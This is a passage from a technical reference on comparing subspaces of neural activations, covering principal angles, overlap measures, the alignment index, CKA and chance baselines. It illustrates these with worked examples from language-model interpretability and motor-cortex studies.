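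Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, proved that the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of V_AᵀV_B, so the search is unnecessary. This r × r matrix contains the inner product of each basis vector of A with each basis vector of B.

Let e1, e2 and e3 be the unit vectors along three coordinate axes, and take the planes

A = span(e1, e2) and B = span(e1, ½e2 + (√3/2)e3).

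The two planes share the line along e1 and are tilted 60° from each other about it. V_AᵀV_B has rows (1, 0) and (0, ½), so the cosines of the principal angles are 1 and 0.5, and the angles are 0° and 60°.

The squared entries of any matrix add up to the same total as its squared singular values. Therefore

overlap(A,B) = (1/r)‖V_AᵀV_B‖_F² = (1/r)(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_r),

which is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 for the two planes. Changing the orthonormal bases only multiplies V_AᵀV_B by a rotation or reflection on each side, which leaves its singular values unchanged. For example, replacing e1 and e2 by (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 − e2)/√2 changes the rows of the matrix to (0.71, 0.35) and (0.71, −0.35), but the squares still add up to 1.25.

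For activations, the overlap is the average share of squared length that remains when a unit vector pointing in a random direction within A is projected onto B. In the example, e1 keeps all of its squared length and e2 keeps a quarter.

The formula is valid only for orthonormal bases. If the basis is two concept vectors of length one whose cosine with each other is 0.8, the computed overlap of their plane with itself is 1.64. A quick test of any implementation is to compare a subspace with itself and check that the result is 1.

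Rounding error is a problem only for very small angles, because the cosine barely changes near zero. In single precision, the cosine of any angle below about 0.014° rounds to 1. Björck and Golub recommend computing the sines of small angles instead, as the singular values of (I − V_AV_Aᵀ)V_B. The rounding error affects measures that use the angles themselves, such as the geodesic distance, but hardly affects the overlap.

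### How the measures differ

Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, list eight distances between subspaces of equal dimension, all of them functions of the principal angles. They also state a theorem that explains why any distance that stays the same when both subspaces rotate together depends only on those angles.

A single number still loses information. Mandolesi (2021), in *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces*, points out that a full description of how two subspaces are inclined requires the whole list. To see what gets lost, add a fourth axis e4 and a plane C that tilts away from A by 37.8° in both of its directions:

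C = span(cos 37.8° e1 + sin 37.8° e3, cos 37.8° e2 + sin 37.8° e4).

Both squared cosines are 0.625, so C has the same overlap with A as B does, although A and C share no line.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (mean squared cosine) | 0.625 | 0.625 | average share of squared length kept when vectors in A are projected onto B | a few shared directions can give the same value as many partly aligned ones |
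| Mean cosine | 0.75 | 0.79 | average closeness of the paired directions | weak alignment looks stronger: cosines of 0.1 give 0.1, against an overlap of 0.01 |
| Smallest angle | 0° | 37.8° | whether the subspaces share any direction | one shared direction out of 200 gives 0° |
| Largest angle | 60° | 37.8° | whether every direction in A has a close match in B | one unmatched direction out of 200 gives 90° |
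| Product of cosines | 0.5 | 0.625 | factor by which areas or volumes in A shrink when projected onto B | falls towards 0 as the rank grows |
| Projection distance (sine of the largest angle) | 0.87 | 0.61 | largest gap between the two projections of one unit vector | depends on the worst direction alone |
| Chordal distance (root of the summed squared sines) | 0.87 | 0.87 | overall difference between the two projection matrices | grows with rank unless divided by √r |
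| Geodesic distance (root of the summed squared angles, in radians) | 1.05 | 0.93 | length of the shortest rotation that carries A onto the other plane | grows with rank unless divided by √r |

B is closer to A by the smallest angle, but C is closer by the geodesic distance. The best measure therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to know if two conditions share any direction, or wants to replace A's subspace with the other condition's without a large error in any direction.

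The mean cosine is common in recent work. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to track changes between consecutive layers in the directions from which a model's prediction can be read. If the mean cosine is m, the overlap lies between m² and m, so a reported mean cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an overlap between 0.09 and 0.3.

A mean angle does not determine the overlap. A and B have a mean angle of 30° and an overlap of 0.625, but two planes with both angles equal to 30° have an overlap of 0.75. A mean angle close to 90° is also easy to misread as more separation than chance would produce. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the subspaces that predict a model's actual accuracy and its stated confidence had a mean angle of 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer. Random subspaces of the same rank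 had a mean angle of 79.1°, so the separation was about what chance would produce.

The smallest and largest principal angles are suited to claims about every direction in a subspace. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel, and argue that the network represents each process in its own orthogonal subspace. Each process needs two dimensions, and the activations of networks trained on independent processes settled into about ten. This count alone doesn't show that the subspaces are orthogonal, because two planes that meet only at the origin span four dimensions whether or not they are perpendicular. Orthogonality requires the smallest principal angle to be 90°. A low overlap is weaker evidence, because two 100-dimensional subspaces that share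 one line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of only 0.01.

The product of cosines is a poor choice at the ranks typical of learned maps. If all 200 cosines are 0.95, the overlap is 0.90 but the product is about 0.00004. A single perpendicular direction makes the product zero, however closely the other 199 align.

"Projection distance" has two meanings. Ye and Lim use it for the sine of the largest angle between the subspaces, which is the largest singular value of P_A − P_B, where P_A and P_B are the projections onto the two subspaces. Other writers use it for the chordal distance, which is computed from the sum of the squared entries of the same matrix. For subspaces of dimension r, the chordal distance equals √(r(1 − overlap)), so at a fixed r it ranks pairs by similarity exactly as the overlap does. *Fisher-IRG* (2026), a study of language and vision models, reports a normalised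 projection distance, the geodesic distance and the mean cosine. It also reports the cosines between individual basis vectors, which can be low even when the subspaces are the same.

For most comparisons, the overlap is the best default. It has a simple meaning, doesn't grow with rank, and takes at most one matrix product to compute. Its main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish B from C, so a researcher should also publish the sorted cosines, which let readers calculate any other measure in the table.

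A high overlap may still be lower than that of a control contrast. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the mean squared cosine to compare rank-four subspaces in a 5,120-dimensional activation space. The overlap between medicine and finance was 0.51 for subspaces derived from persona contrasts and 0.82 for those derived from style contrasts, which served as the control. Because the overlap was higher for style, the paper bases its claim about persona on a separate test of whether one subspace contains another.

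### Subspaces of different rank

Using the same rank on both sides isn't always possible. A probe for the twelve months has at most 11 directions that affect its probabilities, and one for the seven weekdays has at most six. If A has rank k and B has a larger rank l, there are only k principal angles, and the sum S = ‖V_AᵀV_B‖_F² can be divided in two ways:

- S/k is the average share of A that lies inside B.
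- S/l is the average share of B that lies inside A.

If B contains A, then S = k, so S/k is 1 no matter how much larger B is. For example, a single gender direction inside a 200-dimensional subspace gives S/k = 1 and S/l = 0.005. Together, these values show that the larger subspace contains the direction. Many papers report only S/k, where k is the smaller rank. A reader could then take a value of 1 to mean that the subspaces are identical, although a large enough subspace will contain almost anything.

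Ye and Lim extended the usual distances to subspaces of unequal dimension. If A has dimension k and B has a larger dimension l, the distance from A to the nearest k-dimensional subspace inside B equals the distance from B to the nearest l-dimensional subspace that contains A, so either can serve as the distance between A and B. This distance is zero whenever B contains A, so it isn't a true metric. For example, the lines along e1 and e2 are both at distance zero from the plane they span, but at 90° to each other.

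When a researcher clusters many conditions by subspace overlap, a condition with a high-rank subspace can look close to all the others and pull unrelated conditions into one cluster. Mandolesi discusses a product-based angle with the same defect and a version that repairs it, but the repaired angle is 90° for every pair of subspaces with unequal dimensions, so it is useless for comparing them.

A symmetric compromise is S/√(kl), which equals 1 only if the subspaces are identical. It is the cosine between the projection matrices P_A and P_B when each is written as one long vector, and for equal ranks it reduces to the ordinary overlap. It is 0.71 for a line inside a plane and 0.07 for a line inside a 200-dimensional subspace. However, a low value can come from a difference in rank or direction. Reporting S/k, S/l and both ranks avoids this ambiguity.

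### The alignment index

The overlap gives equal weight to every direction in a subspace, although activations may vary a lot along one and very little along another. Neuroscientists often use an index that weights directions by variance. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to compare neural activity while monkeys prepared to reach for a target with neural activity during the reach.

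They took the ten principal components that captured the most variance in each period. They then measured how much of the preparatory variance the ten movement components captured, and divided this by the most that any ten dimensions could capture. In the notation used here,

alignment of A with B = tr(V_BᵀC_AV_B) / (λ₁ + … + λ_r),

where C_A is the covariance matrix of the activations in condition A, λ₁ to λ_r are its r largest eigenvalues, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

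The index can change even when the planes A and B stay the same. Suppose the activations in condition A have variance 9 along e1, variance 1 along e2 and none elsewhere. B captures all of the 9 and a quarter of the 1, so the index is 9.25/10 = 0.925. Swapping the two variances lowers the index to 0.325, because B then captures all of the 1 but only a quarter of the 9. With equal variances, the index is 0.625, the same as the overlap.

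The index also depends on which condition supplies the variance. Suppose condition A has its variance of 9 along the shared direction e1, and condition B has a variance of 1 along e1 and 9 along its other direction. Then B's subspace captures 92.5% of A's variance, but A's subspace captures only 32.5% of B's. Reporting only one of these numbers as "the alignment" of the two conditions would hide most of the difference between them.

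The index can be above 0 even when the subspaces don't overlap, although Elsayed and colleagues describe 0 as the value for that case. It is guaranteed to be 0 only if condition A has no variance outside the r directions kept. Suppose r = 1 and condition A's variance is 9 along e1 and 1 along e2. If condition B's subspace is the line along e2, the overlap is 0 but the index is 1/9, or 0.11. Real activations have some variance in nearly every direction, so the lowest possible index is usually above 0.

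In both monkeys the index was close to zero, and lower than for random subspaces drawn to match the neurons' covariance. But a linear transformation could still predict the movement activity from the preparatory activity, and Elsayed and colleagues call this arrangement "orthogonal but linked". The same could happen in a language model, so a low overlap between two conditions doesn't show that their contents are independent.

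Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, used the index on monkeys that pressed a fixed handle to follow a changing target force. The average was 0.85 for motor units, the groups of muscle fibres that each respond to one spinal neuron, and 0.41 and 0.51 for motor cortex in the two monkeys. Pairs of force patterns that probably required similar control, such as slow waves and slow ramps, reached 0.81, while constant forces and fast waves scored 0.14 and 0.35. The averages for cortex and muscle aren't directly comparable, because random subspaces overlap more when activity occupies fewer dimensions. Four principal components explained 90% of the variance in the motor units, but cortex required more than 75. The differences between pairs within cortex are better evidence that the brain switches between control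 strategies.

For a learned linear map, W_AᵀW_A can replace C_A. The index then measures the share of the map's squared strength that lies in B's subspace. If a map has strength 3 along e1 and strength 1 along e2, the result is again 0.925. This weighting is suitable for measuring how far the two maps respond to the same changes in activations. It is unsuitable for assessing edits made with a pseudo-inverse, because they magnify the weak directions, to which the index gives little weight.

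A researcher who wants a symmetric measure that still includes variance can compare the covariance matrices directly. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) did this for languages in XLM-R, using 262,000 token representations per language. In its standard form, the distance between covariance matrices C_A and C_B is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the eigenvalues of C_A⁻¹C_B. If two conditions occupy the same plane but have variances (9, 1) and (1, 9) along the same two axes, their overlap is 1 and this distance is 3.1. Both matrices must be invertible, so the distance requires more examples than dimensions.

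### Comparing subspaces from different models

Principal angles are meaningful only if both subspaces belong to the same activation space. Different models often have activation spaces with different numbers of dimensions, which leaves V_AᵀV_B undefined. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 2,304 dimensions for one of Google's Gemma models and 1,536 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

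Overlap between subspaces from different models can be misleading even when the dimensions are equal, because the coordinates of a hidden layer are largely arbitrary. Suppose someone copies a model, swaps the first and third coordinates of one layer, and changes the surrounding weights to match. The copy produces the same outputs, but a concept stored in span(e1, e2) in the original is in span(e3, e2) in the copy, so the overlap is 0.5. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* uses this arbitrariness by including subspaces from independently trained models among its baselines for the overlap between two languages.

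One solution is to run the same examples through both models, fit a rotation that maps one set of activations as closely as possible onto the other, and apply it to V_A before computing the overlap. If the dimensions differ, a general linear map can replace the rotation. The fit needs many more examples than dimensions, because otherwise a linear map can match the activations of two unrelated models perfectly. It should also use different examples from those that produced the subspaces.

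The alternative is to compare similarities between examples. The inner products between the activations of n examples form an n × n table called a Gram matrix. Rotating the activation space leaves these inner products unchanged, and the table has the same size for every model. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each model's mean activation before building its table, then computes the cosine between the two models' tables, treating each as one long vector.

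CKA requires the same examples in both conditions, though the representations can have different coordinates. Principal angles can compare subspaces learned from different examples, provided the subspaces share a coordinate system. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) used principal angles to compare probes for different linguistic tasks because the tasks' datasets had different inputs and labels.

Principal angles and CKA can also give different results within one model. Principal angles compare only the spans, while CKA compares how the examples are arranged within them, so *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports both for probes of what a model knows and what it predicts. For example, if the first two coordinates of an activation are always equal, the lines along e1 and e2 have an overlap of 0 and a CKA of 1.

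In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind, with 50 language models from six architecture families. For each model, they found a low-dimensional subspace of the hidden activations that separates correct from incorrect answers on a benchmark. The benchmarks, MMLU, MedQA and AGIEval, all consist of exam questions. To compare subspaces across models, they used a measure they call Gram cosine, which doesn't depend on either model's coordinates.

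On the same benchmark, even models with unrelated architectures had Gram cosines of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly orthogonal, although those for benchmarks with similar cognitive demands partly overlapped. Kim and Lee conclude that the benchmark, not the model, determines the geometry of these subspaces.

The high values may partly reflect the fact that both subspaces were fitted to the same labels. Suppose each model's subspace is a single line, with correct answers at +1 and incorrect ones at −1. The Gram matrix over examples then has an entry of 1 for every pair with the same label and −1 for every other pair. This matrix is identical in both models, so the cosine is 1 even if the models recognise correct answers in different ways. Random subspaces don't control for this because they aren't fitted to the labels.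 A stricter control would be to shuffle the labels once, fit a subspace to the shuffled labels in both models, and check how far the Gram cosine falls.

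## Working out how much overlap chance would give

Two unrelated subspaces almost never have an overlap of exactly 0, so a researcher needs to know what value to expect from subspaces that have nothing to do with each other. If every direction in activation space is equally likely, exact formulas give the answer. Real activations are far from meeting that assumption, though, and unrelated subspaces learned from them can easily exceed the value it predicts. (Numbers in this section without a named source are calculations original to this reference.)

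### The isotropic chance level

Let A be a fixed subspace of dimension p, and let B be drawn uniformly at random from all subspaces of dimension q. We can generate B by taking the span of q vectors with independent Gaussian coordinates (Aubrun, 2021, *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections*).

The sum of the squared cosines is S = tr(P_A P_B), where P_A and P_B are the projections onto the two subspaces. B is drawn from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so the mean of P_B must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Every P_B has trace q, so its mean is (q/d)I and the mean of S is pq/d. Dividing by the smaller rank gives a chance level of max(p,q)/d, or r/d when both ranks equal r. For r = 160 and d = 4,096, this is 0.039.

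To get the spread around this mean, subtract its average from each projection:

Q_A = P_A − (p/d)I and Q_B = P_B − (q/d)I.

Then tr(Q_A Q_B) equals S − pq/d, the deviation from chance. Q_A and Q_B are symmetric matrices with trace zero. Such matrices form a vector space of (d−1)(d+2)/2 dimensions, with tr(Q_A Q_B) as the inner product, and in that space the squared lengths of Q_A and Q_B are p(d−p)/d and q(d−q)/d. Rotating B at random spreads the squared length of Q_B evenly, on average, over all the dimensions. The mean squared deviation is therefore the product of the two squared lengths divided by the number of dimensions:

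Var(S) = 2pq(d−p)(d−q) / (d²(d−1)(d+2)).

For equal ranks, the standard deviation of the overlap is close to √2(1 − r/d)/d. It depends mainly on d and is very small when d is in the thousands. With r = 160 and d = 4,096, it is about 0.0003, so an overlap of 0.045 is about 18 standard deviations above chance.

An overlap of 0.045 is still small, even though it is 18 standard deviations above chance. Two subspaces that shared exactly one of their 160 directions and were otherwise random would have an overlap of 0.0448. The rescaled value (overlap − r/d)/(1 − r/d), which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical subspaces, is 0.006.

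Chance matters more when the ranks differ. Suppose a researcher measures how much of a single concept vector from one condition lies inside the other condition's 200-dimensional subspace. The share expected by chance is 200/4,096, or 0.049, with a standard deviation of 0.005. That standard deviation is about 14 times larger than for two subspaces of rank 160, because there is only one vector to average over.

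### The distribution of the individual cosines

To judge whether two subspaces share any one direction, a researcher needs the distribution of the largest cosine, which the mean and variance don't give. Statisticians worked out this distribution for canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the most strongly correlated combinations of two groups of variables. With n observations, each group of variables spans a subspace of n-dimensional space, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. If the groups are independent and Gaussian, both subspaces are uniformly random. The null distribution in *Multivariate Analysis and Jacobi Ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008) therefore applies to random subspaces of activation space, with d in place of n.

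For equal ranks with d at least 2r, the joint density of the squared cosines t₁, …, t_r is proportional to

∏ t_i^(−1/2) (1 − t_i)^((d−2r−1)/2) × ∏ |t_i − t_j|,

where the second product runs over all pairs. Mathematicians call this distribution a Jacobi ensemble. The second product is zero whenever two cosines coincide, so the cosines keep apart from each other and spread out in nearly the same pattern on every draw. This is why the overlap varies so little. If the 160 squared cosines had the same individual spread but were independent, the standard deviation of their mean would be about nine times larger.

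Aubrun derived the distribution that the angles approach as d grows. For equal ranks, the squared cosines fill the range from 0 to 4(r/d)(1 − r/d). With r = 160 and d = 4,096, the upper end is 0.15, so the largest chance cosine is about 0.39 and the smallest angle is about 67°. Johnstone's approximation accounts for random variation around this edge and gives the largest cosine a median of 0.382 and a 99th percentile of 0.395. A single shared direction would barely change the overlap, but its cosine of 1 would stand out in a sorted list.

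The table gives chance levels for d = 4,096. The last two columns use Aubrun's limit.

| Rank | Overlap (mean squared cosine) | Standard deviation of the overlap | Mean cosine | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.00034 | 0.053 | 0.12 |
| 160 | 0.039 | 0.00033 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.00026 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | 0.00017 | 0.64 | 1 |

In the last row, each subspace has half as many dimensions as the full space, and Aubrun shows that the principal angles are then spread uniformly between 0° and 90°.

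The mean cosine and the mean squared cosine have very different chance levels. At rank 16, a mean cosine of 0.05 is at chance, while a mean squared cosine of 0.05 is almost 13 times the chance level. When r is much smaller than d, the chance mean cosine is roughly 0.85√(r/d), which falls far more slowly as d grows than the chance mean squared cosine, r/d.

### Why the isotropic level is too easy to exceed

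Most of the variance in activations lies in relatively few dimensions of the activation space, and most methods for learning a map can find directions only where the activations vary. Two maps can therefore overlap just because they were learned from activations that vary in the same few dimensions.

Suppose d = 8,192 but the activations vary in only 100 dimensions, with equal variance in each. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces within those 100 dimensions have an average overlap of 16/100, or 0.16. The isotropic formula gives 16/8,192, or 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.00017. A researcher who used that formula would report an overlap more than 900 standard deviations above chance for two subspaces related only by lying in the same 100 dimensions.

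An overlap above the isotropic level shows only that the two subspaces are not uniformly random, which is already expected. To support a claim that two conditions use the same mechanism, the overlap has to exceed what unrelated subspaces from the same network would give.

### Matching the covariance of the activations

A covariance-matched comparison replaces uniform draws with draws that favour the directions in which activations vary most. One way to draw a random subspace like this is to estimate the covariance matrix of the activations, draw r Gaussian vectors with that covariance, and orthonormalise them. Drawing one random subspace for each of the two being compared gives one chance overlap, and a few thousand repetitions give its distribution.

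Unequal variance raises the overlap expected by chance, and in two dimensions the increase can be calculated exactly. If the activations have equal variance along both axes, two random lines have an average squared cosine of 0.5. If the variances are 9 and 1, a random line has on average three quarters of its squared length along the first axis, and the chance level rises to 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

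Elsayed and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study motor cortex. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another during reaches to eight targets. The alignment index between preparation and movement was close to zero, but ten-dimensional subspaces can be nearly orthogonal by chance if the activity has enough dimensions. To test this, they estimated the neurons' covariance from all times in the task, used it to draw 10,000 random samples of subspaces, and computed the alignment index for each. The real index was lower than the random ones in both monkeys (p < 0.001). The same pattern appeared in separate recordings from a task with many more types of reach.

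This finding depended on the choice of chance level. For ten-dimensional subspaces, the isotropic level of overlap is only 0.08 with 127 neurons and 0.10 with 98, so a measured overlap could not fall far below it. The matched level is higher because the activity is concentrated in fewer dimensions. Elsayed and colleagues could therefore say that preparation and movement were more separate than expected by chance, whereas an isotropic comparison might have shown only that they were not aligned.

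They also compared the data with four simulated models of motor cortex, all of which gave a significantly higher index than the real neurons. In three of these models, preparatory activity avoids the directions that drive the muscles but stays partly or wholly inside the subspace used for movement. This comparison is more informative than a comparison with random draws because it tests specific proposals about how the cortex works.

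The same overlap can be above one chance level and below another. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons in people who used a joystick to chase prey on a screen. They mapped how each neuron's firing depended on the position of the player's avatar and, separately, on the position of the prey. The alignment index between the avatar maps and the maps for the prey that the player went on to catch was 0.15, roughly nine times the value expected from uniformly random subspaces (about 0.017). But it was significantly lower than the index for 1,000 random subspaces that matched the combined covariance of the two sets of maps.

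The layout of the data explains most of the difference. Each map divides the screen into 36 squares, so removing each neuron's average leaves each set of maps with at most 35 dimensions. Two sets therefore span at most 70 of the 726 dimensions. Random ten-dimensional subspaces within those 70 would have an index of about 0.17, and more if the draws favoured the dimensions with the most variance. Chericoni and colleagues describe the subspaces as "semi-orthogonal", partly because the index was above zero. An index above zero is weak evidence of sharing, since random subspaces have one too.

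Even a covariance-matched comparison can hide real sharing if the researcher estimates C from the pooled activations of the two conditions. Suppose each condition fills ten dimensions evenly and the researcher keeps r = 10. If the conditions use the same ten dimensions, the pooled activations fill only those ten. Every random subspace drawn from them is then the whole ten-dimensional space, so the chance overlap is 1, the same as the observed overlap. If the conditions are orthogonal, the pooled activations fill 20 dimensions, so the chance overlap is 0.5 and the observed overlap is 0. Pooling therefore suits claims of separation, such as that of Elsayed and colleagues, better than claims of sharing.

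To test for sharing in a language model, it makes more sense to estimate C from a broad sample of text at the same layer and token position. An overlap above chance then means that the two conditions agree more than expected from the general shape of the activations. With learned maps for both conditions, a researcher can also draw each random subspace using the covariance of its own condition. The overlap then has to exceed what would arise just because both sets of activations vary in similar directions.

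An overlap below matched chance doesn't show that the network has a dedicated mechanism for keeping two conditions apart. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* (Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues, 2023) models motor cortex with neurons that each have one preferred direction during preparation and another during movement. In the paper's recordings, the two preferred directions had a correlation of 0.4. In the model, changes in individual neurons' tuning can account for the observed degree of orthogonality between the preparation and movement subspaces.

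The number of draws limits how small a p-value can be. If k of N random overlaps are at least as high as the real one, a safe estimate of the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), which cannot go below about 0.001 with 1,000 draws or 0.0001 with 10,000. Apart from lowering this limit, more draws make the estimate more precise but don't make the comparison stricter.

### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels generates chance subspaces with the same procedure that produced the real ones, unlike drawing random subspaces from a covariance matrix. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels within each condition, learns both maps again and computes the overlap between their subspaces, then repeats this many times. Shuffling removes only the link between activations and labels, and keeps the activations, class sizes and fitting method the same.

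For subspaces based on differences between class means, shuffling the class labels comes close to the covariance-matched comparison, because the difference between the means of two randomly chosen groups of activations is approximately Gaussian, with a covariance proportional to the activation covariance C. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies that difference by the inverse of C, so the directions it finds after shuffling have a covariance proportional to C⁻¹ and favour the dimensions with the least variance. Drawing random directions with covariance C would therefore give the wrong chance level for this method.

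In the two-dimensional example with variances of 9 and 1, the chance overlap is 0.625 if both conditions use mean differences or both use discriminant analysis. If one condition uses mean differences and the other uses discriminant analysis, the chance overlap drops to 0.375, which is below the isotropic value of 0.5. Shuffling gives the right chance overlap in all three cases without requiring a formula.

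The shuffle has to keep related examples together. If a dataset contains ten prompts about Osaka, all ten should receive the same new label, because shuffling them individually would treat near-copies as independent evidence. When the two conditions use different examples, the researcher should shuffle each condition's labels separately.

Chericoni and colleagues shuffled labels in this way to test decoders. They trained a decoder to tell left from right using activity related to one agent's position, applied it to activity related to another's, and compared its accuracy with the accuracies from 500 shuffles. The same method could be applied to overlap by recomputing the subspaces after each shuffle.

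An overlap above the shuffled level shows that the labels matter in both conditions, but they may matter for an uninteresting reason. If correct answers are longer than incorrect ones in both datasets, both maps could pick up length. Shuffling would not reveal this, because it breaks the labels' link to length as well as to correctness.

### Using unrelated concepts as controls

A researcher can look for such shared influences by learning maps for concepts that should be unrelated to the ones under study. Suppose the maps from cities to countries and from animals to classes overlap by 0.2, and covariance-matched subspaces overlap by 0.1. If a map from verbs to their tenses also overlaps by 0.2 with each of these two maps, the overlap is not specific to hierarchies. All three maps may depend on a few directions that influence almost any output at that layer.

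The controls should match the real conditions in rank, number of examples and number of classes, and the model should perform about equally well on both. A single control concept is not enough to establish a chance level, because it might be related to one of the conditions. With five controls, the lowest possible estimated p-value is 1/6, which occurs when the real overlap is higher than all five control overlaps.

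For averaged Jacobians, an unrelated relation is often the most practical control, because the method computes derivatives at individual prompts and has no labels to shuffle. The style contrasts in the persona study from the previous section were this kind of control, and they are the reason the study did not base its claim on overlap.

### Comparing with independently trained models

Similar subspaces might also appear in any network that learns the task, because of its architecture or the way training works. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* controlled for this with subspaces from separately trained models. Each model was a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common.

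For each language, the study averaged the final activations for every possible answer, subtracted the mean across answers, and used SVD to keep eight of the 128 dimensions. The mean cosine between the two languages' subspaces was 0.944, averaged over 20 models. For the same language in two independently trained models it was 0.216, and for random subspaces it was 0.211. (In terms of squared cosines, the random value is 8/128, or 0.06, while the value between languages is at least 0.89.)

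The closeness of 0.216 to 0.211 shows that neither the task nor the architecture pushes the answers towards particular coordinates. The control is also less strict than it looks. Each model has its own arbitrary coordinates, so independently trained models will often overlap at close to the isotropic level. Measuring how much two unrelated kinds of information overlap inside a single model requires a control from that same model.

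The study also tested whether the shared subspace affects the output. Removing one language's eight directions from the activations lowered accuracy in the other language by 98.9 percentage points, while removing eight directions taken from an independent model lowered it by 0.1 points. The two languages therefore depend on the same part of the activation space.

Even so, the two languages represented the same number differently. After training on addition alone, the cosine between their directions for the same answer averaged 0.015. Applying one language's output vocabulary to the other's activations gave the right answer 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. This mismatch is possible because 12,656 ways of relabeling the numbers keep every sum correct, so addition doesn't require both languages to use the same direction for "five".

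Training the models to find the larger of two numbers as well as their sum removes this freedom, because only one labelling preserves the order of the numbers. The average cosine between matching answers rose to 0.843, while the mean cosine between the subspaces barely changed, at 0.924. A classifier trained in one language to recognise sums equal to 0 or 1 scored near the 50% chance level in the other language when the models had learned only addition, but 77 to 78% when they had also learned to find the larger number. Even an overlap far above every chance level therefore may not show whether two conditions represent corresponding concepts in the same way.

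### Statistical significance and size

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied how language models internally distinguish factual answers from hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, one of general questions and two of dialogues. For each model and dataset, they subtracted the mean activation for factual examples from the mean for hallucinated ones, then compared the resulting directions across datasets.

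The absolute cosines between directions from different datasets ranged from 0.075 to 0.154, and Lee and colleagues call the directions "nearly orthogonal". They also note that random directions in about 4,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.013, so the directions are clearly related. The cosine between random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 here. The lowest observed value is therefore more than four standard deviations from zero, and the highest is about ten.

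Both descriptions are correct. The number of standard deviations measures how surprising the cosine would be if the directions were uniformly random, while the squared cosine measures how much the directions have in common. The highest cosine has a square of 0.024, so about 2.4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. That is roughly 100 times the isotropic level but still very little.

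It is less clear whether these cosines exceed a stricter chance level. Random directions in a space of k dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.8/√k. Across the three models and three pairs of datasets, the average absolute cosine was 0.116, which is what chance would give if the activations varied evenly in about 47 dimensions. The comparison with 0.013 can't rule out that possibility. Absolute values also hide negative cosines, which would mean that the direction for hallucinations in one dataset points slightly towards factual answers in another.

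For comparison, Lee and colleagues split the dataset of general questions into two halves with different question categories. The directions from the two halves had an average cosine of 0.849, about seven times the average between datasets. For squared cosines, the ratio is about 50. They take the gap as evidence that different datasets contain different types of hallucination, rather than that the directions reflect quirks of each dataset. The split doesn't distinguish these explanations well, because the two halves share a format and labelling conventions as well as similar hallucinations. Testing one type of hallucination in two formats would distinguish them better.

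Directions with a higher cosine seemed to transfer better. Across six combinations of training and test dataset, the correlation between the cosine and performance on the new dataset was 0.86. But six is a small sample, and the combinations come from only three pairs of datasets. Swapping the training and test datasets in a pair leaves the cosine unchanged, so there are at most three different cosine values.

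A small pilot in the same study shows that a direction can fail on new data even when its cosine with the direction for that data is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues took the direction learned from prepared pairs of answers and applied it to answers that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated itself. Its cosine with the direction for the generated answers was −0.095, more than five standard deviations from zero on the isotropic assumption. The original direction detected hallucinations in the generated answers slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random hallucinated answer above a random factual one) of 0.477.

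## Working out how much overlap estimation error removes

Two estimates of the same subspace rarely have an overlap of 1, because each depends on a limited set of examples and often on a random seed. If the overlap between cities and animals is 0.3, a researcher can't judge how different the two conditions are without knowing how far two separate estimates for cities would overlap. If these also overlapped by 0.3, the low score would be no evidence that the conditions differ. (Calculations in this section without a named source, and the invented examples, are original to this reference.)

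### Bounds on the effect of error

Let W be the map that unlimited data would give, and W + E the map that the researcher gets. The Davis–Kahan theorem, for symmetric matrices such as covariances, and Wedin's theorem, for all others, limit how far the error E can tilt the subspace. In both, the sine of the angle of tilt is at most the size of the error divided by the gap between the strengths kept and the strengths discarded.

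The original versions mix true and estimated strengths when they measure the gap. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved versions that need only the true ones. For the top r eigenvectors of a covariance matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, their bound implies that the estimated and true subspaces satisfy

overlap ≥ 1 − (2‖E‖ / (λ_r − λ_{r+1}))²,

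where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. With a gap of 2 and an error of 0.2, the overlap is at least 0.96. With an error of 1, the bound falls to 0, which is true of any two subspaces.

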